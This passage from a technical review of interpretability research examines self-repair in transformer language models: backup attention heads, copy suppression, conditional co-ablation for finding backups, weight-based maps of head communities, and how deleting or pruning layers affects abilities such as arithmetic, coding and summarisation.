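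Normalisation also affects estimates of the direct effect. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) calculated the direct effects of heads in GPT-2 small with the divisor frozen, and again with the divisor recalculated after subtracting the head's output. The two estimates differed by 49% of the average effect. The difference disappeared when the researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 models to work with a constant divisor, which made the models' predictions only slightly worse. Any self-repair in these models must come from something other than normalisation, so comparing them with the originals could give a better estimate of how much self-repair normalisation causes.

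A similar effect occurs inside a single attention head, because its weights must sum to one. Suppose a head gives a weight of 0.45 to each of two positions that carry the same information, and 0.10 to all other positions combined. If an experimenter blocks one of the two, the other's weight rises to 0.45/0.55 = 0.82, so the total weight on that information falls only from 0.90 to 0.82. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) calls this attention self-repair and proves that it can make an important position look unimportant to methods that rely on very small changes in attention scores.

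### Copy suppression and other opposing components

Some components lower the logit of whatever the model is about to predict. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied one such attention head in layer 10 of GPT-2 small. After "All's fair in love and", earlier components raise the logit of "love", because words in a text often recur. The head detects this prediction, attends to the earlier "love" and lowers the logit of "love" as the next word, which makes the correct word, "war", more likely. This behaviour accounts for 76.9% of the head's effect on the model's predictions in ordinary text.

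The same head lowers the score of the right answer when that answer is copied from earlier in the text. In the "Mary and John" task, several heads copy "Mary" to the output, and copy suppression removes part of what they add. If the copying heads add 3 to the logit of "Mary" and the suppressing head responds by subtracting 1, removing the copying heads lowers the logit by only 2, because the subtraction stops too. McDougall and colleagues removed the three main copying heads and found that two suppressing heads accounted for 39% of the resulting self-repair. Backup heads, which copy "Mary" themselves once the main heads are gone, accounted for another part.

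Individual neurons in feedforward layers can work in the same way. Rushing and Nanda removed one head near the end of Llama-7B and examined the last feedforward layer, which has 11,008 neurons. In over 40% of cases, a single neuron made up for 10% of the head's direct effect. In the models they tested, the neurons that compensated most had often been lowering the right token's logit before the head was removed. These neurons varied with the text. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the top ten on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

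The role of these few neurons is easy to overstate, because Rushing and Nanda picked them for each token after seeing which had changed most, and among thousands of neurons some will change a lot by chance. About 40% of the neurons in the layer also shifted slightly, in directions that largely cancelled out. The top neurons' contributions can therefore add up to more than the entire layer repairs.

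### Does anything switch on?

An ordinary ablation compares a model with and without a component, so it cannot show whether a later component switches on when the first one fails or always responds in proportion to the first one's output. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, tested this by varying the strength of the intervention. They asked four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters whether simple factual statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the effect on the verdict.

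They adjusted these neurons on a scale, λ, based on each neuron's values for the true and false versions of a statement. At λ = 1 the neuron has its normal value, at 0 it has the midpoint between the two and so carries no information about the verdict, and at −1 it has the value for the opposite version. At each setting, they measured how much selected later components, such as single neurons or parts of attention heads, contributed to the correct verdict. They fitted a straight line:

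contribution = own + γλ

Here γ is the slope of the component's response to the adjusted neurons, and "own" is what the component contributes when those neurons carry no information. Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. The slope was negative in 52 of these, so they supported the verdict more, or opposed it less, as the signal weakened. Ahmad and colleagues call them counterweights. Lines fitted at three settings also predicted the results at two intermediate settings fairly well (R² between 0.65 and 0.91, depending on the model). A component that stayed inactive until the signal crossed some threshold would not produce a straight line.

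The researchers conclude that self-repair happens when opposition already present in the intact model is released. Their fitted lines for two neurons in Mistral-7B show that this account describes some components better than others.

| Neuron | Normal signal | No signal | Reversed signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 31, neuron 8773 | −0.79 | −0.39 | about 0 |
| Layer 24, neuron 4907 | about 0 | +0.10 | +0.19 |

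The first neuron opposes the verdict in the intact model and opposes it less once the signal is removed, as in erasure. The second contributes almost nothing in the intact model but supports the verdict once the signal is removed. It therefore acts as a backup, even though it responds linearly to the signal, with no threshold at which it switches on. A linear response can thus produce either reduced erasure or replacement.

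Ahmad and colleagues go further and argue that self-repair has a single explanation, but their evidence is too narrow to support that. Most of it comes from one true-or-false task, and they chose the 81 components because the components' weights are linked to words such as "true" and "false". In the "Mary and John" task, seven of the ten GPT-2 small heads they could test followed the straight-line rule. They also found that normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the change in the three neurons they checked. This does not contradict Rushing and Nanda's estimate, because Ahmad and colleagues swapped the signal for its opposite, which need not shorten the residual stream as a deletion does.

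Layers often oppose each other even in an intact model. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared the vectors that layers add to the residual stream using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. In five of seven model families, each layer partly reversed the one before it, with an average similarity of about −0.2. When the researchers doubled a layer's output, the next layer opposed it more strongly. When they removed the output, the similarity became positive in some layers, especially early ones, meaning that the next layer wrote partly in the direction of the missing output.

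This cannot be the source of all self-repair, because researchers first observed self-repair in GPT-2, one of the two families without the pattern. Opposition between neighbours also does not always make single removals look harmless. *Accordion* (2026) describes a model that can run some of its layers twice. Removing the second pass of layers 7, 8 and 9 one at a time raised the prediction error by amounts that added up to 24.65 units, but removing all three together raised it by only 8.07. For layers four apart, the joint effect was close to the sum of the separate effects. One possible reason is that the neighbours of a removed layer still correct for output that is no longer there, although the paper does not identify a mechanism.

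### Why self-repair might exist

Language models ordinarily run with all their layers, so it is unclear why training would make them compensate for a missing one. An early suggestion was dropout, a training method that sets random internal values to zero so that the network cannot rely too heavily on any one of them. GPT-2 small, where researchers first observed backup heads, was trained with dropout. However, Chinchilla also shows self-repair and was trained without dropout, so dropout is not required.

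Dropout might still increase self-repair. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) reports that self-repair of one GPT-2 head grew as the researchers fine-tuned the model on the "Mary and John" task. They suspect that dropout contributed but did not test this. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that dropout reduces opposition between neighbouring layers, since the two model families without this opposition, GPT-2 and Phi, both use dropout.

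McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training may produce a "natural dropout". If weight updates occasionally break a component, a model will lose less accuracy when its other components can compensate. The opposition between neighbouring layers does appear to be learned, since in OLMo 7B it was absent 5% of the way through training and had begun to appear by 21%. But this timing does not show what purpose, if any, the opposition serves.

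Another explanation is that models refine their predictions iteratively, with each layer reducing whatever error remains in the residual stream. If one layer fails to make a correction, a later layer can still make it, so self-repair would occur without any special defence against damage. Rushing and Nanda found some heads that fit this account. When they added the output of one GPT-2 medium head back into its own input, the head's direct effect fell, as though its task were already done. Other heads became more active. Rushing and Nanda also noted that some basic heads, such as those that track the previous token, do not seem to benefit from self-repair, and that some circuits need their steps in a fixed order.

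Later evidence is mixed. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) found in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* that the second half of Llama 3.1 70B mostly makes small adjustments to the current prediction, as the refinement account implies. However, skipping one of these layers changed the outputs of later ones relatively little. We might expect a larger change if each layer corrected the errors left by earlier ones, although a small change in a long vector can still make a large difference to one token's logit. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026), a study of tabular-data models, cites self-repair as support for iterative refinement, but this support is weak because self-repair is the effect that needs explaining.

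Self-repair could also be a side effect of features that are useful in an undamaged model. Normalisation stabilises training, and its contribution to repair follows from how it is calculated. Copy suppression may prevent overconfidence, since the layer-10 head makes GPT-2 small less overconfident, whereas most of the model's other heads make it more so. McDougall and colleagues also consider whether such heads form to suppress careless copying, and leave the question open. In either case, training would favour the head for what it does in the intact model. The side-effect explanation is the best supported for these two mechanisms, but it does not explain why one attention layer should take over from another.

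### Lost scores and lost features

Measuring the answer's logit after ablating a single layer does not show how much of that layer's function the rest of the model has replaced. Suppose attention layer 18 raises the logit of "Warsaw" and also records that the answer is a city in Poland, which later layers use to continue the text. If attention layer 20 restores only the logit, the model will get the next word right but may make mistakes in the rest of the sentence. McGrath and colleagues found that most later attention layers had nearly the same direct effects after an ablation as before. Either layer 20 had restored the features those layers depended on, or those layers had never depended on layer 18's features.

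Other results suggest that the response involves more than the answer's score. In GPT-2 small, McDougall and colleagues removed the part of the copying heads' signal to the backup heads that points towards the right name's logit. Most of the backup heads behaved much as before, so they must have been responding mainly to something else in the signal. The positive similarity that Patrawala and colleagues found after removing a layer's output also concerns the entire vector, not just one token's score. Neither result shows that later layers receive usable replacements for the features they lost.

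A more direct test would be to ablate layer 18 while holding layer 20 at its output from the intact run, so that layer 20 cannot compensate. If layer 20 normally replaces only the score, the answer's logit should fall further, but most later layers should change little, except those that respond to the score itself. If layer 20 also replaces features, the layers that use those features should change too.

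## How are backup components found?

Experimenters find a backup by removing the component it can replace and then testing the rest of the model again. The best-studied backups are in GPT-2 small's circuit for the "Mary and John" task, which researchers call indirect object identification because the word missing after "John gave a drink to" is the indirect object of "gave".

### Three name-movers and eight backups

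In the circuit Wang and colleagues describe, the heads that detect the repeated "John" affect the answer indirectly. Other heads carry this information to the last position, where it steers the name-movers' attention away from "John". The name-movers then copy the remaining name to the output.

The researchers identified the name-movers by path patching. They replaced a head's output with its output on a sentence containing three unrelated names, but only along the direct route to the logits, so other heads still received the original output. Three heads raised the margin of "Mary" over "John" far more than the rest: heads 6 and 9 in layer 9 and head 0 in layer 10, counting from zero. These heads gave the right name an average of 59% of their attention. They also copy names in general. When the researchers passed a name's vector through one of these heads, the name was among the five highest-scoring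 tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

When the name-mover heads were removed, eight other heads in layers 9 to 11 took over part of the copying. Gong and colleagues later measured how well these backups preserve the answer. They set the heads' outputs to zero and used a single sentence template, on which the intact model's average margin was 2.57.

| Heads removed | Sum of the separate losses | Loss when removed together |
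|---|---|---|
| Three name-movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Eight backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All eleven | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Removing the name-movers lowered the margin by only 0.28, to 2.29. Removing the backups lowered it by 0.30 in the intact model, but by a further 1.02 once the name-movers were gone. This larger effect explains why the joint loss mentioned earlier is 1.9 times the sum of the separate losses.

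Even so, the model kept about half its margin without any of the eleven heads and answered 71% of the prompts correctly. The eleven heads are therefore necessary as a group on some prompts but not on most.

The direct effects show where the compensation came from. The second-to-last row is what remains of the margin after subtracting the direct effects of all the heads.

| Source | Intact model | Name-movers removed | Change |
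|---|---|---|---|
| Three name-movers | +2.52 | 0 | −2.52 |
| Eight backups | +0.57 | +1.68 | +1.11 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | +0.39 | +1.17 |
| Everything else | +0.26 | +0.22 | −0.04 |
| **Margin** | **2.57** | **2.29** | **−0.28** |

By this count, the eight backups supplied only about half of the compensation, though Gong and colleagues attribute the small loss to them. The rest came from the other 133 heads, whose combined effect changed from opposing the right answer to supporting it. This fits McDougall and colleagues' finding that two heads that suppress copied names account for much of the self-repair on this task.

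The backups become more important gradually as the name-movers weaken. When the researchers scaled down the name-movers' outputs in steps of a quarter, the average loss from also removing a backup rose almost linearly, from 0.047 to 0.104. The backups were already partly active in the intact model, where they contributed 0.57 to the margin.

Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern in the feedforward layers, which they did not study in detail. GPT-2 small still did the task well after they removed any single feedforward layer except the first, but it failed when they removed all eleven after the first. Removing that much of a 12-layer model would probably damage almost any ability, so this is weaker evidence for backups than the results for the heads.

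### Conditional co-ablation

Finding the eight backups required someone to notice that other heads had changed after the name-movers were gone. Gong and colleagues turned this into a general procedure, which they call conditional co-ablation. The analyst supplies a primary set, meaning the components whose backups are to be found. The procedure then has five steps:

1. Run the intact model on a set of prompts and record the logits of every token in the vocabulary.
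2. Remove each remaining head alone and measure how much the logits change.
3. Remove the whole primary set and record the new logits.
4. With the primary set still missing, remove each remaining head in turn and measure how much the logits change from those recorded in step 3.
5. Subtract each head's result in step 2 from its result in step 4, and rank the heads by the difference.

Suppose removing head B changes the output by 0.01 when the name-movers are present and by 0.09 when they are missing, while removing head C changes it by 0.20 and 0.21. Head C has a larger effect in both conditions, but its effect barely depends on the name-movers. Head B ranks above C because its effect grows by 0.08 when the name-movers are missing, while C's grows by 0.01.

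The size of a change is a weighted variance. If v is the change in a token's logit and p is the token's probability in the intact model, then

size = average over prompts of Σ p × (v − v̄)²

where the sum runs over the vocabulary and v̄ is the average of v weighted by p. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so it counts as zero. The weights make changes in likely tokens count for more.

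The procedure doesn't require the right answer, but it also ignores the direction of a change. Two heads can receive the same score even if, once the primary set is removed, removing one hurts the prediction of "Mary" more than before and removing the other helps it more than before. A high rank therefore indicates that a head's influence depends on the primary set, but further tests are needed to determine whether the head replaces it.

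The number of passes over the prompts grows in proportion to the number of heads. GPT-2 small has 141 candidates after excluding the three name-movers, and scoring them takes 283 passes in addition to the intact run. Testing every candidate with each name-mover separately would take 567 passes and would miss interactions among three or more heads. Removing the whole primary set at once captures every interaction between a candidate and any combination of heads in that set. On one GPU, scoring took about 6 seconds for GPT-2 small and 6 minutes for Llama-3.1-8B.

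### Why the intact model can hide a backup

Gong and colleagues prove that some backups are invisible to the usual measurements of the intact model. Their example has a primary path q, which equals 1 when it is present and 0 when it is removed, and a backup whose output is b = 1. Together they contribute

contribution to the answer = q + (1 − q) × b

While the primary path is present, the backup's output b is multiplied by zero. Removing the backup or adjusting it slightly therefore changes nothing, and its gradient is zero. An irrelevant head that also outputs 1 but has no connection to the answer has the same activity, gradient and removal effect, so any score calculated from these three measurements must give the two heads the same value. Once the primary path is removed (q = 0), removing the backup as well eliminates the whole contribution, while removing the irrelevant head still does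 nothing.

The proof covers only scores based on those three measurements of each head. Other measurements of the intact model may still reveal backups, because a real backup usually differs from an irrelevant head in some visible way. In the intact GPT-2 small, the documented backups gave "Mary" an average of 19% of their attention, compared with 3% for other heads. Ranking heads by that attention identifies the backups very well, but this requires knowing in advance what a name-mover attends to.

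### Recovering the documented backups

The researchers scored each ranking by its ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup head ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup head. Random rankings average 0.5, and a perfect ranking scores 1.

| Basis of the ranking | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|
| Effect of removing each head from the intact model | 0.603 |
| Best standard intact-model score, a gradient-based estimate | 0.665 |
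| Effect of removing each head after the name-movers | 0.758 |
| Growth between the two conditions (conditional co-ablation) | 0.941 |

Comparing the two conditions matters more than the exact method of measuring effects. The gradient-based estimate reached 0.938 when the researchers applied the same subtraction to it.

A score of 0.941 means that the ranking places the backup higher in about 1,000 of the 1,064 pairs formed by matching each of the eight backups with each of the 133 other heads. But only four of the eight backups appear in its top eight, and six in its top 20. Some unlabelled heads near the top may also take part in the repair, since the documented list may be incomplete.

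The test is also somewhat circular, because Wang and colleagues identified the backups by removing the same name-movers. Gong and colleagues therefore built another reference list without removing any heads. It contained five heads that attend to names and can copy them but contribute little in the intact model. Three of the five were documented backups. Conditional co-ablation scored 0.983 on this list, and single removal scored 0.444. A simpler method, which looks for heads whose activity in the intact model rises and falls with that of the name-movers, did nearly as well at 0.955.

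The ranking of backup heads depends on which heads are missing and not just on how much damage their removal does. To test whether any damage would make the same late heads more important, the researchers searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name-movers in effect on the margin, size of the change to the output, and average depth. With these sets as the primary set, the documented backups ranked slightly worse than chance, with a ROC-AUC of about 0.40. The heads that carry information about "John" to the name-movers gave 0.69.

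Knowing only part of the primary set can be enough to find the backups. Supplying just one of the three name-movers still gave a score of 0.94. Adding unrelated heads did more harm, lowering the score to 0.92 with one and to 0.74 with four. Normalisation accounts for some self-repair, but it did not explain the result, since holding the divisors at their intact values raised the score to 0.983.

### Do the recovered heads carry the repair?

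A head can become more important after an ablation without making up for the loss. To test for compensation, Gong and colleagues removed the name-movers while freezing eight selected heads at their outputs from the intact run. If the margin falls further than it does without freezing, those heads' response to the removal had been supporting the answer.

They also tested completeness by removing the name-movers from both a circuit and the full model. Incompleteness is the difference between the two resulting drops in the margin. A circuit without backups had an incompleteness of 0.47. The last column shows incompleteness after adding the selected heads.

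| How the eight heads were selected | Documented backups included | Margin lost by freezing | Incompleteness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documented list | 8 | 0.57 | 0.30 |
| Conditional co-ablation | 4 | 0.90 | 0.24 |
| Effect after the name-movers' removal | 1 | 0.03 | 0.18 |
| Activity that varies with the name-movers' | 3 | 1.97 | 0.40 |
| Gradient-based score on the intact model | 0 | 1.36 | 0.31 |
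| Random | 0.25 on average | 0.27 | 0.50 |

Freezing the heads chosen by conditional co-ablation caused a loss of 0.90, so their response supports the answer. But a large loss is not specific to backups. Freezing the gradient-based selection, which contained no documented backups, caused an even larger loss. Freezing heads that suppress "Mary" would produce such a loss, because it keeps the suppression at full strength when it would otherwise weaken.

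A low incompleteness score is not specific to selections that contain many backups either. The lowest score, 0.18, belongs to a selection with only one documented backup and almost no effect in the freezing test. The case for conditional co-ablation is that it does fairly well on all three measures, which no other selection method in the table does.

There is weaker evidence that its selection can replace the documented list. The researchers removed the name-movers with each set of eight heads and compared the margins prompt by prompt. The average difference was 0.99, which they describe as a close match, but removing the documented backups lowers the average margin by only 1.02, and random sets of eight heads gave a difference of 1.24. The probabilities over the whole vocabulary matched better, with a KL divergence of 0.17 compared with 0.47 for random sets.

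### Eight other models

No other model has a documented list of backups, so Gong and colleagues tested a more general prediction on copying. Induction heads attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy it. If a text contains "A B" and later "A", they raise the logit of "B". In each model, the researchers took the four strongest induction heads as the primary set and used conditional co-ablation to select ten more heads. They then removed all fourteen and measured how much worse the model became at predicting repeated sequences of random tokens.

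The table gives this loss as a multiple of the loss from removing the same four induction heads and ten random heads.

| Model | Conditional co-ablation | Largest effects in the intact model | Next ten induction heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 1.88 | 2.04 | 1.91 |
| Pythia-410M | 6.57 | 6.56 | 4.87 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 4.98 | 3.94 | 3.74 |
| GPT-Neo-1.3B | 4.60 | 8.76 | 6.94 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.99 | 2.74 | 2.50 |
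| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 22.46 | 3.15 | 3.68 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 2.80 | 2.55 | 4.05 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 2.89 | 3.82 | 1.84 |

Conditional co-ablation beat random selection in all eight models. It beat the next ten induction heads and the heads with the largest effects in the intact model in five models each. A gradient-based score averaged slightly higher than conditional co-ablation across model families (6.86 versus 6.70). Conditional co-ablation therefore finds heads that matter to copying in other models, but simpler methods often find heads that matter as much. A larger loss also does not prove that the extra heads are backups, since some could contribute to copying independently.

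A more direct test used freezing in GPT-2 small. It covered primary sets from four parts of the model's circuitry, with three versions of the prompts for each. The ranking agreed with how much each head contributed to the repair in 11 of the 12 cases, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12.

The procedure needs a primary set to start from, so in a circuit nobody has studied, an analyst first has to find some of the main components by other means. If two components mask each other's importance equally well, there may be no obvious component to start with.

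### A group found from the weights

Another approach looks for groups of heads before choosing any behaviour to study. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, used only a model's weights to estimate which components can pass information to each other. (This is a different Wang from the lead author of the "Mary and John" study.) Let W be the matrix through which one component writes to the residual stream and R the matrix through which a later one takes its input. Their coupling is

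C = ‖RW‖ / (‖R‖ × ‖W‖)

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. C is 0 if the later component ignores every direction in which the earlier one writes, and 1 if both use a single shared direction. A high value shows that two components could communicate, not that they do so on a given prompt.

In GPT-2 small, 1,051 of 28,512 possible links between heads were unusually strong. A standard clustering algorithm divided the linked heads into five communities. The 30 heads in one community included all five that Wang had separately identified as induction heads, as well as two of the three name-movers.

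To test this community, Wang gave the model 128 random tokens followed by the same 128 tokens again. Only the second half can be predicted, by copying the first, so the difference in prediction error between the halves measures copying from the prompt. Fixing the outputs of all 30 heads at their averages removed 94.7% of this difference. Doing the same to random sets with the same number of heads in each layer removed a median of 1.9%.

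The paper's appendix gives a breakdown of the result. The previous-token head in the table adds information about the preceding token to each position. Induction heads need this information to find the right token to copy.

| Heads removed | Number of heads | Copying destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| Induction heads | 5 | 60.8% |
| Previous-token head | 1 | 1.9% |
| Other members of the community | 24 | 13.5% |
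| Previous-token head and other members | 25 | 72.9% |
| Whole community | 30 | 94.7% |

The most striking result is for the 25 heads that are not induction heads. Removing only the previous-token head destroyed 1.9%, and removing only the other 24 destroyed 13.5%, but removing all 25 together destroyed 72.9%, far more than the sum of 15.4%. Each part must therefore be able to largely compensate for the loss of the other. Some of the 24 may also supply information about the previous token, so that the induction heads lose it only when those heads and the previous-token head are all removed.

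By contrast, ablating the five induction heads and the 25 others together did less damage than the sum of their separate effects, 133.7%. Some of this shortfall is unavoidable, because little more than 100% of an ability can be lost. We would also expect a shortfall if the 25 heads mainly feed the induction heads, since the two groups would then be steps in a single route. Ablating two parts of the same community together can therefore do more or less damage than the sum of their separate effects, depending on how an experimenter divides the community.

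Wang calls the members other than the induction heads "individually near-inert". The breakdown directly supports this only for the previous-token head, the only head it tests alone. The other 24 had a small effect as a group, but this result is hard to interpret because one of the random sets used as a control for them destroyed 36.1%.

The pattern also appeared in GPT-2 medium, where the five strongest induction heads accounted for only 4.7% of copying and a community of 47 heads for 93.4%. Results for some other models are less clear. In Pythia-2.8B, the community had 443 of the model's 1,024 heads. In GPT-Neo-125M, removing random heads destroyed 63.5% or more of copying, so little can be inferred from the loss caused by removing the community.

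### Deleting two directions from the residual stream

Wang also used the map to find a small part of the residual stream that copying depends on. Wang pooled the matrices of all the heads with the embedding and unembedding matrices, found the ten directions with the strongest total coupling, and kept the two most closely related to a token's position relative to its identity. At the input to every layer, and again before the unembedding, Wang subtracted the part of the residual stream that lies along these two directions.

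This destroyed 82–96% of copying in six models, from GPT-2 small to Pythia-6.9B, whose residual stream has 4,096 dimensions. Deleting two random directions destroyed at most 3%. The first deletion leaves every component in place but removes part of what each one writes, so the necessary "group" here is not a set of components.

Deleting the two directions also damaged other predictions much more than we might expect from the 94.7% figure for the community. In GPT-2 small, removing the community raised the prediction error on ordinary text by 0.51 nats, while deleting the two directions raised it by 1.6. Each additional nat divides the probability of the right token by about 2.7 on average. In the three Pythia models, deleting the directions raised the error by 8.1 to 9.7 nats. Guessing uniformly among 50,000 tokens would give a total error of about 10.8, so these models had lost most of their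 ability to predict any text. Only the GPT-2 results suggest that the two directions are at all specific to copying.

### When removing more reverses the error

*A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* reports a case in which a larger removal restored one ability and destroyed another, whereas in the examples so far, removing more components has mostly meant losing more of an ability. The experiments used small four-layer transformers trained on associative recall, where the prompt lists pairs of symbols and the model has to give the partner of one of them.

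A marker indicates whether the symbol in the question is plain or coded. Suppose the pairs are A–1, B–2 and C–3, and the code always writes A as B. The answer is 2 if the question shows a plain B, but 1 if the B is coded, because it then stands for A. A model that does not use the marker will make one of two recognisable errors. It will either decode every symbol and answer 1 for a plain B, or treat every symbol as plain and answer 2 for a coded B.

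In one trained model, removing the main direction in which a first-layer attention head contributed to this choice caused the first error. Also removing the corresponding directions from that layer's feedforward sublayer caused the second error.

| Removed from | Plain prompts | Coded prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Head only | 93% wrongly decoded | 96.3% correct |
| Head and feedforward layer | 99.7% correct | 97.7% wrongly taken literally |

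Additive effects can explain such a reversal. The margin is the score of the literal reading minus that of the decoded one, so it should be positive on plain prompts and negative on coded ones. If a removal leaves both kinds of prompt with the same margin, the sign of that margin determines which error the model makes. Removing another component can shift both margins by the same amount and push them past zero. In this model, the larger removal shifted them by 6.3 on average, while the midpoint between the intact margins was 4.2 from zero.

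Only one of the five models showed the full reversal. The others made at least one of the errors less consistently. In another model, trained to recall pairs in both directions, removing more components reversed the error on two of the 60 pairs of prompts tested.

An overall accuracy score would not have shown the reversal. With equal numbers of plain and coded prompts, the model is right about half the time whether the head is removed alone or together with the feedforward layer. An experimenter looking only at that average would conclude that the layer made no difference once the head was gone, even though removing it changed the answer to almost every prompt.

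## Which abilities survive when whole layers or shared representations are removed?

A transformer can still run with one of its layers deleted. Each layer only adds its output to the residual stream, so if layer 18 is deleted, the stream goes straight from layer 17 to layer 19. This is equivalent to zero-ablating layer 18's attention heads and feedforward network at every position.

Much of the evidence comes from layer pruning, which removes layers to make models smaller and faster. In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) measured a speed-up of about 1.3 times after removing a quarter of the layers from two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. Pruning studies usually delete several layers at once, and many retrain the model before testing it, so their scores partly reflect what the remaining layers learned during retraining.

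A common way to choose which layers to delete is to calculate each layer's Block Influence and remove those with the lowest values:

Block Influence = 1 − average cosine similarity between the residual stream before and after the layer

A low value does not show that a layer is dispensable. Suppose the stream has length 100 and a layer adds a perpendicular vector of length 5. The similarity is 0.999 and the Block Influence only 0.001, but those 5 units could be what separates "Warsaw" from "Kraków". The ranking also depends on the text used to calculate it. In the 36-layer Qwen3-8B, the three lowest-ranked layers were 20, 17 and 21 on passages from books but 2, 3 and 1 on competition mathematics, as Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2025) found in *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains*. (This is a third lead author named Wang.)

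In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024), Lad, Lee and colleagues deleted single layers or swapped neighbouring ones without retraining, and the models kept 72–95% of their accuracy at predicting the next token. Changes to the first and last layers did the most damage. They proposed that models work in four stages: combining tokens into larger units, building up features of the text, turning these into candidate predictions, and suppressing the irrelevant ones. Later tests of specific abilities showed that some are much more fragile than next-token prediction.

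### Deleting one layer at a time

In *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2025) deleted each of Llama-3.1-8B's 32 layers in turn and tested the model without retraining it.

| Task | Model | Where deletion hurt most | Largest loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking up the value paired with a key | Llama-3.1-8B | First few layers | About 80 points |
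| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | Llama-3.1-8B | Early layers | About 30 points |
| MathQA (multiple-choice mathematics) | Llama-3.1-8B | Early layers, with losses into the middle | About 6 points |
| GSM8K (school mathematics with written solutions) | Qwen3-8B | Certain layers, including 6, 23 and 35 | More than 50 points |

In the table, retrieval and everyday knowledge seem to need only the early layers, while mathematics seems to need layers throughout the model. Part of this difference comes from how Song and colleagues scored the tasks. They scored the first three by comparing the probabilities the model gave to fixed answers, but for GSM8K the model had to write out a solution. When they scored the same general-knowledge questions (the MMLU benchmark) both ways, only the earliest layers mattered for comparing fixed answers, but middle and late layers also mattered when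 the model had to write its answer.

Writing is more fragile partly because errors accumulate. Suppose a solution has 100 steps and the intact model gets each one wrong 0.1% of the time, so it completes about 90% of solutions without an error. If deleting a layer raises the error rate to 0.6% per step, multiple-choice scores will hardly change, but the share of correct solutions will fall to about 55%.

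Song and colleagues conclude that reasoning relies mainly on deeper layers, but their results vary by model. When Llama-3.1-8B solved GSM8K problems step by step, deleting early and middle layers did the most damage. In Qwen3-8B, the last layer was among the most important. Removing certain single heads there lowered the score by about 60 points, while removing most others had little or no effect. Those few heads are nearly individually necessary for the task. This fits what is known about self-repair, since no later layer can compensate for a head in the last one. But heads that close to the output might be needed to write a well-formed answer rather than to do the mathematics.

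Deleting a layer from Llama-3.1-8B also did less damage to its answers to science questions when the prompt included a relevant passage, especially if the layer was a middle or late one. Similarly, Merullo and colleagues found that copying an answer survives the removal of late feedforward layers better than recalling one does, although the Llama experiment removed whole layers, and only one at a time.

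### Summaries, arithmetic and code

Shrestha and colleagues deleted single layers from the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Some deletions, such as those of certain early layers in Qwen and certain late layers in Llama, did almost no harm. Others sharply reduced performance in mathematics and coding. News summaries mostly held up, except when a deletion made the model's writing degenerate in general.

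Bad writing does not explain all the losses in mathematics. In one test, the models were given 200 short sums such as (7 + 5) − 6 and scored only on whether the correct digit was their top prediction for the next token. Deleting single layers near the middle substantially lowered Llama's accuracy, even though it had nothing to write out. Coding failed in a different way. Without layer 23, Qwen often closed brackets incorrectly, which is enough to stop a program from running.

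Deleting several layers together was far more destructive. Deleting eight of Llama's 32 layers reduced its GSM8K accuracy from 79.3% to 0.9%, and deleting seven of Qwen's reduced its accuracy from 89.4% to 2.1%. Retraining on GSM8K's practice problems raised Llama to 51.5% at best and Qwen to 65.2%. The layers deleted from Llama were probably late ones, because Wang and colleagues' ranking of Llama-3.1-8B by the same kind of measure puts layers 22 to 29 lowest. If so, Llama needs the group as a whole to solve these problems, although the group probably includes some of the late layers that the model could lose individually with little effect.

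Most of the other results for groups come from models retrained on a more general set of about 90,000 prompts, with answers written by the intact model. The table shows how much of its original score Llama kept after this retraining.

| Layers deleted from Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | Coding (HumanEval+) | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two with the lowest Block Influence | 93% | 81% | 98% |
| Last two | 87% | 86% | 4% |
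| Eight with the lowest Block Influence | 76% | 63% | 75% |
| Last eight | 63% | 56% | 3% |

Summarisation was the most robust ability when the researchers deleted single layers, but here it collapses first. If the eight layers with the lowest Block Influence are 22 to 29, the two groups of eight share six layers and differ mainly in whether they include the last two. Summarisation may therefore depend on those two layers.

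Results from retraining on different data undermine this conclusion. With the eight low-influence layers deleted, Llama kept 75–86% of its summarisation score after learning from the intact model's answers, but only 6–7% after learning from the datasets' own answers. A version without its last eight layers kept 64% after another round of training. The collapse therefore depends on how the model was retrained as well as on which layers it lost. Mistral kept no more than 11% of its summarisation score under any combination of deletion and retraining, even though one version kept 88% on a coding test.

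Qwen followed the expected pattern. After losing the seven layers with the lowest Block Influence and being retrained, it kept 86% of its summarisation score but only 33% of its GSM8K score and 28% of its HumanEval+ score. The removed layers were probably in the middle, since layers 12 to 18 have the lowest Block Influence in a model derived from Qwen. Removing the last seven layers instead left 60%, 15% and 14% of those scores. Removing the low-influence layers cut Qwen's accuracy on one-digit sums from 96% to 37%, and retraining raised it only to 74%. Its accuracy at supplying a missing bracket fell from 85% to 40% and recovered to 49.5%.

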